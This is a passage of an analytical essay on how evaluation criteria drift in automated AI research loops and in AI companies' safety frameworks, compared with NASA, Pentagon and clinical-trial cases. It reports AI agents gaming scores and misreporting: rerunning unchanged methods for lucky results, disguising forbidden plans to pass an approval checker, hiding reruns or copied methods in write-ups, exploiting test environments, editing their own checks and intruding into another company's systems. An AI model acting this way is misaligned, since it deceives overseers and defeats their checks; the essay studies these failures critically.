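*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, did the rewriting and stayed the same throughout. The system accepted 7 of the agent's 99 proposals, and the other 92 either scored too low or didn't work. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749.

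Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected based on private scores had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on the public score would have kept them.

Seven acceptances are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. If all 100 agents had been equally good and their grades had differed only by chance, the second grade would have had a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of acceptances would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. One other run accepted two rewrites, and another accepted four. The winning grade is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of many noisy grades.

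Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that played no part in choosing the agents. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Starting agent | Final agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contest problems | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | Machine-learning research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
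| WeatherBench 2 | Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly outperformed the starting agent on the first three, but its lead over the production agent is convincing only on ALE-Bench. WeatherBench 2 was a single task with three attempts per agent, but the final agent found much the same good solution every time, while the starting and production agents each found it at most once. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the new harness outscored Claude Fable 5, a more expensive model, in the old harness on the same budget.

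The loop was able to affect private scoring on one task. The scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, unlike the agent that removed markers from its own log. Even so, later agents could earn points that earlier ones had lost to the crash. Rescoring the starting agent with the patch would show how much this contributed to the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

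Weco also tested whether an improved agent was better at improving agents, a requirement for progress to accelerate. An agent from the middle of the run did the rewriting in three new runs, and the production agent did it in three others. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, which shows no sign of acceleration, but with only three runs per agent, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

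### Less reward hacking without a direct penalty

The researchers measured reward hacking by having the agent write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. The loop had never included this kind of work. The agent saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself on a fixed test input. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code for three types of model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had been more than 2 percent faster by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

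The rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for both an agent from the middle of the run and the production agent, and 32 percent for the final agent. Out of 38 combinations of kernel and model, the number of cases fell from 21 for the starting agent to 12 for the final one. That drop is only slightly more than chance would be likely to produce, and the final agent had just three fewer cases than the production agent. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer kernels that looked fast. The definition doesn't require intent to cheat, since a kernel honestly tuned to the test input can fail in training.

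If the fall is real, the most likely reason is that the loop penalized something similar. A solution that did well on the public score and badly on the private one lowered its agent's grade, so rewrites that encouraged such solutions tended to lose. The habits that survived may have carried over to kernels. For example, the final agent's prompts always include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable. The agent also gained a rule meant to pass over lucky high scores, but on the outside benchmarks the rule never changed which solution the agent chose. If the same was true on kernels, the rule can't explain the fall. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites lowered the rate.

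### Ten failures that already had measures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that did AI safety research under a fixed score. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the trained model.

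The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that achieved 80, 80 and 10 percent on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. A zero on any benchmark would make the overall score zero. An agent therefore gained little by fitting one benchmark and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

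According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold fellowships, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods helped in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Much of the improvement was therefore not specific to particular tests.

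Having the measures in advance made this possible. The agents could make roughly 150 scored attempts at a failure without a person judging any of them. The researchers could hold back one benchmark because others existed for the same failure. Training also needed more than one benchmark, because training against only one did not produce a result that generalized. Since the score was already settled, each agent could write up its method and reasons before training. The system froze this text, as in a clinical trial registry, so the agent could not invent a better rationale after seeing the result.

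The agents' best methods also outscored the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had made proposals for. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result mainly shows the advantage of having many attempts and a score that is easy to compute.

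Some agents tried to exploit that advantage dishonestly. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), and the researchers excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that approved methods. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, since a monitor can miss cheating, but most of the cheating seems to have accomplished little.

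In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The result is less impressive because the agent was optimizing the same Petri audit that produced these figures. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the two versions could still differ considerably in other ways.

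### What agents claimed and what they achieved

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a more open-ended test by the research organization Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model, implement it and beat a strong existing baseline. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training.

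| Agent | What its write-up suggested | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method that improved performance | At most 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training; the useful part resembled earlier methods |
| Claude Fable 5 | A new method that improved performance | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | A method of its own | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO that it did not acknowledge |
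| Claude Fable 5.1 | One substantive new idea | The idea contributed little to the score |

Sol and Fable 5 both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will be about 3 points above the method's average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention Sol's own reruns. Fixing the metric does little to prevent this kind of inflation if the agent can decide how many times to try and which result to report.

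The 15 percent figure also depends on the researchers' judgment. They excluded gains from reruns and compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, which is reasonable because Sol's method was slower. They published the more generous figure too, so readers can see how much that choice mattered. The test covers only one human-made method, so it is weak evidence of how agents would do against research in general.

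Running the final measurement separately removes some of this discretion. In Chi, Li and colleagues' *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), an agent has four hours to improve a research project's training code, using a quick approximate score. It can submit only source code. The researchers then run that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluator the agent can't access, so a model that scored well by luck during the four hours doesn't count. On some tasks, the approximate and final scores draw on the same data collection, so the agent may have seen some of the final test material.

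The scale runs from 0 for a model that has learned nothing to 1 for a perfect result, with the project's original code at 0.1. The average across 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below 0.1 because they made the code worse or produced no usable model. The best system averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original code to a perfect score.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results from newer models on 45 AI research tasks, each scored on a hidden test. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing an average of 29.7 percent of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. A perfect score may be impossible on many of these tasks, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean people would do much better.

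### The price of a fixed score

A fixed score becomes less useful as agents approach its maximum. The Red Queen team found this with its unchanging reviewer. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, halving its error rate will raise its expected score by only one point, while chance typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that AI systems saturate new benchmarks year after year.

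Agents can also learn a hidden test from its scores alone. On a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions, an agent could change one answer at a time and keep each change that raised the total. After 101 scorings it would have every answer right without understanding any of the questions. AIDE² leaked much less, because its grades were noisy averages and the outer agent was rewriting a program instead of answering questions. But that agent saw the private grades of earlier versions, so the private tasks were no longer a fully held-out test for the outer loop, which is why the four outside benchmarks matter so much.

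A more direct danger is that an agent may hack its test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in its test environment to learn about hidden tests or answers. Answers can also leak into training data as a test ages. Newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper, so InnovationEval could no longer measure whether they would have invented the method themselves.

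Many research goals have no score good enough to hold fixed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily verified results, unlike much real research. Where no such test exists, researchers may have to rely on human or model judges, and models are still poor judges of research proposals. Even where benchmarks exist, they can miss part of what people want. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained the same base model, and the researchers evaluated the resulting models on 20 benchmarks and by asking people to rate them. The correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings was 0.73, so models that made more progress on the benchmarks usually, but not always, got higher ratings.

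Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare alignment failures may have no benchmark, which leaves their research agents with nothing to optimize. Other failures may be measurable but appear only after the AI being tested has worked for days. A method that takes 30 minutes to train could take a week to test. If a research agent needed 150 attempts to find a good method, testing them one at a time would take almost three years.

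## How AI companies revise their own standards

Only the people running these experiments could change how the agents were scored. AI companies have the same power over their safety standards. Each company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests its own models for them, and can later rewrite the standard. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both rely heavily on AI agents in their research, have each published more than one version of their standards, so outsiders can trace some of the changes.

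### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as significantly helping a person with a science degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put in place a specified set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The last version of this kind, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became too capable for the security then in place.

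Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a company would feel the most pressure to continue.

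In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) explained that it made the change partly because the old thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company might find it impossible to implement the strictest safeguards. If a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI development proceeded. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

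Changing the standard openly was better than quietly weakening a definition, which would have been harder to notice. The change was also double-loop by Argyris's definition, because Anthropic changed its aim. It had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, and it now aims to limit the total risk from all developers. Calling the change double-loop doesn't imply that the new aim is better.

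Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, rejected competition as a justification. He told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies had stalled regulation for years, so "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, the race might not have escalated. This is a strong objection to the companies' past conduct, but it doesn't show that a pause by one company would now reduce the risk.

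A different objection concerns what Anthropic had promised. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarizes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. But the policy already had an exception before 2026. A footnote on page 13 of version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to "lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The opening summary, however, stated the commitment with no exception.

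Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen". This means it changed the rule before having to apply it. But unlike a clinical researcher who changes an outcome measure before unblinding, Anthropic already knew that some of its models were close to the old thresholds.

Version 3.0 also introduced a list of public safety goals. Anthropic promised to try not to revise these goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is close to a written rule against criteria drift, but it covers only the goals and not the policy itself.

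### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models that it rated medium risk or lower after adding safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the ratings with two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model before deployment and from a Critical model during development.

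In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also said that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the release had happened, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

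The reasoning is plausible in some cases. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model, while a rival's safeguards on an equally capable model stop only 20 percent. Many attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra protection prevents less harm than before. But OpenAI could meet the last condition by stopping 21 percent, just above the rival's rate. The limit on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that limit. If every company adopted a similar clause, one careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their safeguards, and the next careless company could lower them further.

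Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause is at least easier to find than Anthropic's footnote from the same spring. OpenAI wrote it before needing it, like the rules of an adaptive clinical trial, but unlike those rules, it does not specify the size of the change.

On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

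OpenAI paused the work on its model Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold. Some training of Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI wrote these requirements after the model existed, when it knew how much research they would delay, although it could reasonably say that it had now specified the safeguards and stopped whatever lacked them.

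OpenAI didn't mention the clause about rivals in either announcement. It promised to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects this promise to a second event. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on rules for what to document before continuing a large training run.

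In 2023, OpenAI gave a dedicated Preparedness team the technical work and the upkeep of the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Twelve frameworks and their change logs

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall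 with methods already in use.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company whose document lacks detail would score badly. Choosing and weighting the criteria also involves judgment. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its scores don't apply to the new policy.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argue that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting legitimately or retreating from its commitments. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between its main rounds of safety tests from three months to six. A reader who had only the two versions of the policy could not tell whether Anthropic made the change because of something it had learned about testing or simply to do less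 testing.

Anthropic relaxed a testing deadline that it had just missed. On its policy page, the company disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late and said the short testing interval had led to rushed work. Because this is on record, readers can weigh the explanation against the timing of the change. The table lists three other changes for which a company gave a reason.

| Change | Reason given | Grounds for doubt |
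|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders is more likely | Anthropic first had to apply ASL-3 that same month |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | It doesn't fit the criteria for severe harm | OpenAI introduced its five criteria for tracked risks in the same revision |
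| Anthropic, May 2026: new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | It better matches the threat | A model that gives significant help, but can't replace a leading specialist, no longer counts |

None of these doubts proves that the change was wrong. A change log lets people debate whether it was, but the company writes the log and chooses what to include.

The log also gives the least detail about the largest change. Anthropic's policy requires the company to record the differences between versions. The log's entry for version 3.0 calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the explanatory post. The policy page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. A list of the commitments that Anthropic had dropped would have been readable, even if a marked-up copy of the complete rewrite was not.

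A company can also relax a vague standard without revising the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for High models "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. Stelling and colleagues found similar language across the industry, including promises that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing. If a company changes what it counts as enough from one model to the next, the change won't appear in a change log.

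The law could make this worse, because a company is easier to fine if its commitments are precise. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large AI developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### Defining automated research

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research.

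| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Doing all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher; a second, higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, now clearly of progress in AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
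| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped the threshold. This may have had little practical effect, because Anthropic already had the security that the threshold required, and the new policy calls for regular reports on whether its models could sabotage its work. But Anthropic no longer has to state whether a model has crossed the old threshold, so readers lose a way to compare new models with earlier ones.

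The April revision is the best justified. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling each researcher's output. These can be very different because research also needs computing power. If progress grew with the square root of research labor, for instance, doubling every researcher's output would speed it up by only about 41 percent. The ambiguity was visible in the wording, so the argument for fixing it didn't depend on how any model had performed. Anthropic credited the readers, explained the change and published a marked-up copy. But it chose the meaning that is harder to reach, and outsiders can't check whether it had meant that from the start.

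Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test because it means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year. Doubling that rate would multiply the scale by 81 (9²) in a year, rather than by 18.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the acceleration part of the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept research progress at its old pace. For example, research might have slowed to half that pace without the tools, and the tools might double it. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which a steady trend gives little reason to expect. That makes sense for this purpose, but a company could owe half its progress to AI without crossing that part of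 the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher. A model crosses it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed test would trigger too late. At five times the old pace, seven months would bring almost three years of progress. The test for a superhuman scientist could trigger sooner, but the framework doesn't define "superhuman". The critique also notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked risk except self-improvement.

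### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used a different measure. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic defined the measure, and its own models rated the work. The measure is not part of the automated-research threshold in the July policy, and Anthropic published the estimate after the months it covered. Outsiders could not repeat the estimate without the company's confidential research records.

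The low February figure is some evidence that the models did not simply overcredit Claude. If they had wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 10 percent or more. But the models could still have overcredited Claude more by August. A newer model may have replaced the one that did the rating, or work shared by people and Claude, the hardest to classify, may have become more common. Rating the February work again with the August model and instructions would test the first possibility, and having people check a sample of shared work would test the second.

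The percentage also depends on which projects are counted and how they are weighted. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and Claude then starts 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted. If each project counts equally, Claude leads 35 of 135, or 26 percent, although people lead as many as before. Weighting projects by importance would give a lower figure, but then someone has to judge importance.

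A different measure makes the same company look far more automated. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Both figures may be accurate, since people can direct research while Claude writes the code. Anyone could make Anthropic's automation look advanced or limited by choosing which figure to cite.

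### OpenAI's research intern

Also in September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post titled "Research acceleration" that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI had set the goal and the September deadline about a year earlier, and it also judged that it had succeeded. Setting a deadline in advance is better than announcing a goal only after reaching it, because it makes failure possible. But "intern" is vague, since some human interns need constant help and others publish important papers. Unless OpenAI had also fixed the tasks and the pass mark in advance, it could decide what "intern" meant after seeing what its agents could do.

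The intern goal also doesn't match the scale in OpenAI's safety framework, which defines the High threshold for self-improvement as the equivalent of giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Outsiders therefore can't tell from OpenAI meeting the goal how close it is to the threshold at which stronger security becomes mandatory.

In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", published in November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed assigned research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

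That variation makes the overall rate hard to interpret, because the rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If these were the only two types of task, an overall rate of 46 percent would mean that about 39 percent of the tasks were monitoring. If researchers noticed what the agents were good at and raised that share to 60 percent, the overall rate would rise to about 57 percent with no improvement in the agents. If they instead handed over harder work, the rate could fall while the agents improved. Outsiders don't have the tasks, so they can't tell how much of the rise from 23 to 46 percent came from a change in the mix of tasks. OpenAI could find out by running the October agents on the March tasks, and could publish the result without publishing the tasks.

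## What the cases share and where they differ

AI companies can rewrite the safety thresholds that apply to their own models, much as Pentagon officials could replace the cost baselines for their own programs. The table compares all eight cases, human and automated. Most of the cases drew attention because a standard had changed or easily could have, so they can't show how often standards change in general.

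| Case | Criterion | Who could change it | Was the change open? | Pressure behind it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's O-rings | Acceptable seal damage, at first none | Managers at Marshall and Thiokol | On record flight by flight, but never as one overall change | Launch schedule and contract fees | An investigation after the accident |
| Weapons costs | The baseline for cost growth | Pentagon officials | Inside the Pentagon; Congress could learn of it much later | Avoiding a reported breach | An audit that Congress requested |
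| Clinical trials | The primary outcome | The researchers | Rarely disclosed in the paper | Reporting a successful trial | Comparison with registries and protocols |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A check for invented tool use | The agent, against instructions | No, but the archive kept the edit | Selection for high scores | Researchers reading the code |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The reviewer that scores papers | A fixed rule, and the researchers between epochs | Yes | The old reviewer accepted nearly everything | Tests on labeled human papers |
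| AI-designed evaluations | Questions, graders and weights | The agents, until the researchers froze them | Yes | Matching the visible benchmarks | Hidden benchmarks |
| Research under a fixed score | A private or separately computed score | The researchers, apart from one repair by an agent | Yes; the repair was visible in the code | Raising the score | Reading the final agent's code |
| AI companies | Safety thresholds | The companies | Usually, with gaps in the change logs | Competition, and models close to a threshold | Comparison of published versions |

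### Patterns and exceptions

In five of the eight cases, the people or agents being judged could change the criterion. The other three are experiments in which researchers kept part of the evaluation out of the agents' reach. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, hid eight benchmarks from the agents designing evaluations. The separation was not complete in these experiments, since one of Weco's research agents patched a private scoring script. The agent repaired the script rather than exploiting it, so access to the scoring doesn't always lead to abuse.

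Most of the changes in the five cases made success easier to report. The evidence for this is weakest for clinical trials, where the bias toward significant results may be modest. Some standards became stricter. The Red Queen search settled on a reviewer that accepted fewer papers. Congress added a second test of weapons costs in 2006, but it also made allowances for programs already far over budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A fighter was more than 50 percent above its original estimate, yet did not count as a breach under the new rules.

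Many of the changes had a sensible explanation when considered alone. The Rogers Commission described how such steps added up at NASA, where managers at first did not see that the joint was faulty, later knew but did not repair it, and finally judged the risk acceptable. By then, rejecting the damage would have meant stopping flights while engineers redesigned the joint, so accepting it looked more attractive than it would have at the start. Switched outcomes in clinical trials are the main exception, because researchers usually gave no explanation.

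Comparison with an unaltered record, such as a first cost estimate or an old registry entry, usually exposed the change, but someone had to make the comparison. GAO examined the Pentagon's baselines because worried members of Congress asked it to. NASA's files showed the original standard, but outsiders read them only after an accident. The necessary records can also arrive late. GAO noted in 2011 that the Pentagon had not submitted its full annual cost reports during the previous two changes of administration, which may have affected when breaches appeared.

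### What changes when the loop is automated

The shuttle flew 24 times in the five years before Challenger, about once every ten weeks. Weco's system tried 99 rewrites of a research agent in eight days, about one every two hours. If a reviewer needed a full day for each rewrite, checking them all would take about 20 working weeks. Checking only the seven rewrites the system accepted would be much more practical, since it would take seven working days.

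That shortcut would not help much with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps nearly every working version as a possible parent. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the system evaluates its own modifications without human intervention. Its run on hallucinated tool use lasted 150 iterations, so a reviewer could have had to read up to 150 edits.

An edit is also easier to read than to understand. Srikanth and colleagues write that their improved agents "remain complex and difficult to interpret", and that it is unclear which components help and which are left over from earlier rewrites. A reviewer can ask an engineer why a change was necessary. An agent will also give a reason, but the comment about a "structured format" in the Darwin Gödel Machine's code shows that a plausible reason may be weak evidence that the change was needed.

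Copies of one model also make a poor panel of judges. If each judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote of three judges that make mistakes independently will be wrong about 2.8 percent of the time, but a vote of three copies that make identical mistakes will still be wrong 10 percent of the time.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examines 2,160 recorded attempts at a benchmark for conversational agents. When the researchers called an AI judge twice on the same attempt, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 48.8 to 68.3 percent of the time, depending on the tasks and the model. A judge's consistency is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, though these figures alone don't establish which evaluator was right.

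In the Red Queen system, the agents and their judges share code as well as a language model. Iacob and colleagues report that 83 percent of the accepted changes in their DeepSWE search altered code that both the coder and the reviewer used. They consider this an advantage because one improvement can help both. But a single fault can also mislead both, and the coder and reviewer might then agree for the wrong reason.

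People share errors too. Thiokol's engineers and the managers who overruled them both used past flights as their standard. Independent judges also need to be reliable. The AI safety researchers who compared research proposals for *TASTE* agreed about as often as chance would predict, so adding a few more researchers would not have produced a clear standard.

A human judge may also have a professional reputation to protect, a duty to a licensing body, or a conscience that makes silence difficult. Using a model to grade papers loses these protections, since it has no career to lose and cannot resign in protest, but they also failed at NASA before the Challenger launch. Conscience helped produce an objection, but the Rogers Commission found that the officials who approved the launch never heard it. It also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference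 the night before.

People can also have career reasons to stay silent. Thiokol's managers had an important customer to please. An AI judge gains nothing personally from an on-time launch, but whoever selects or trains the judge may, and can choose a lenient one.

Automated loops have some advantages that no organization can match. NASA could not repeat a launch at a different temperature to see whether the O-rings would have survived. Researchers can restore an old agent, give it the same task and change one thing, if the underlying language model is still available. They can also log every edit and score. A frozen evaluator will apply the same standard to the thousandth result as to the first, so fatigue or repeated damage won't loosen the standard. But it also keeps the same weaknesses, and a loop has many chances to find them.

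### Simulated companies

Some explanations in organizational theory rely on human motives, such as pride and ambition, that software lacks. Argyris thought people avoid questioning objectives because they fear embarrassment, and Jordan and Audia thought managers redefine success to protect their self-image. Neither explanation should be applied to AI agents without new evidence.

The aspiration formula is different because it is only arithmetic, which works the same way for programs as for managers. Vaughan's explanation of NASA's decisions falls in between. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarizes the pressures as demands for business-like efficiency, "production pressures, allegiance to hierarchy, and rule-following". AI agents have no loyalty to a boss in the human sense, but they work under time limits and budgets, and developers train them to follow instructions.

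Two recent experiments test the comparison more directly by building companies out of AI agents. In the first, *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), language models played a company with sixteen roles through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. In each period, departments proposed strategies, a critic called the Red Team attacked them, and a board made a decision, which a judge then scored. For the six periods that began between 1990 and 2020, the judge compared the decision with what had happened.

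In one of the four runs, the Red Team set numerical conditions for abandoning each plan. For example, the company was to stop if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirmed that a problem kept recurring. The board adopted these conditions in every period, and the company ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years without ever building a product.

The judge nevertheless gave this company the highest average score for the historical periods, 66 out of 100. One of the five measures rewarded companies for not using knowledge of later events, and a company that commits itself to very little is unlikely to reveal such knowledge. Ghosh's figures imply that without that measure the company would have narrowly ranked last. It averaged 51.3 out of 80 on the other four measures, weighted equally, while the other three companies averaged 51.7, 52.0 and 54.0.

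The experiment also contains an accidental case of criteria drift. Ghosh's protocol did not specify how the judge should combine the five measures into a total. In the run with the cautious company, every total was twice the sum of the measures. In another run, the judge based the total on an overall impression, which was usually lower. When Ghosh recalculated all the totals in the same way, the difference between the highest and lowest averages fell from 6.0 points to 3.7.

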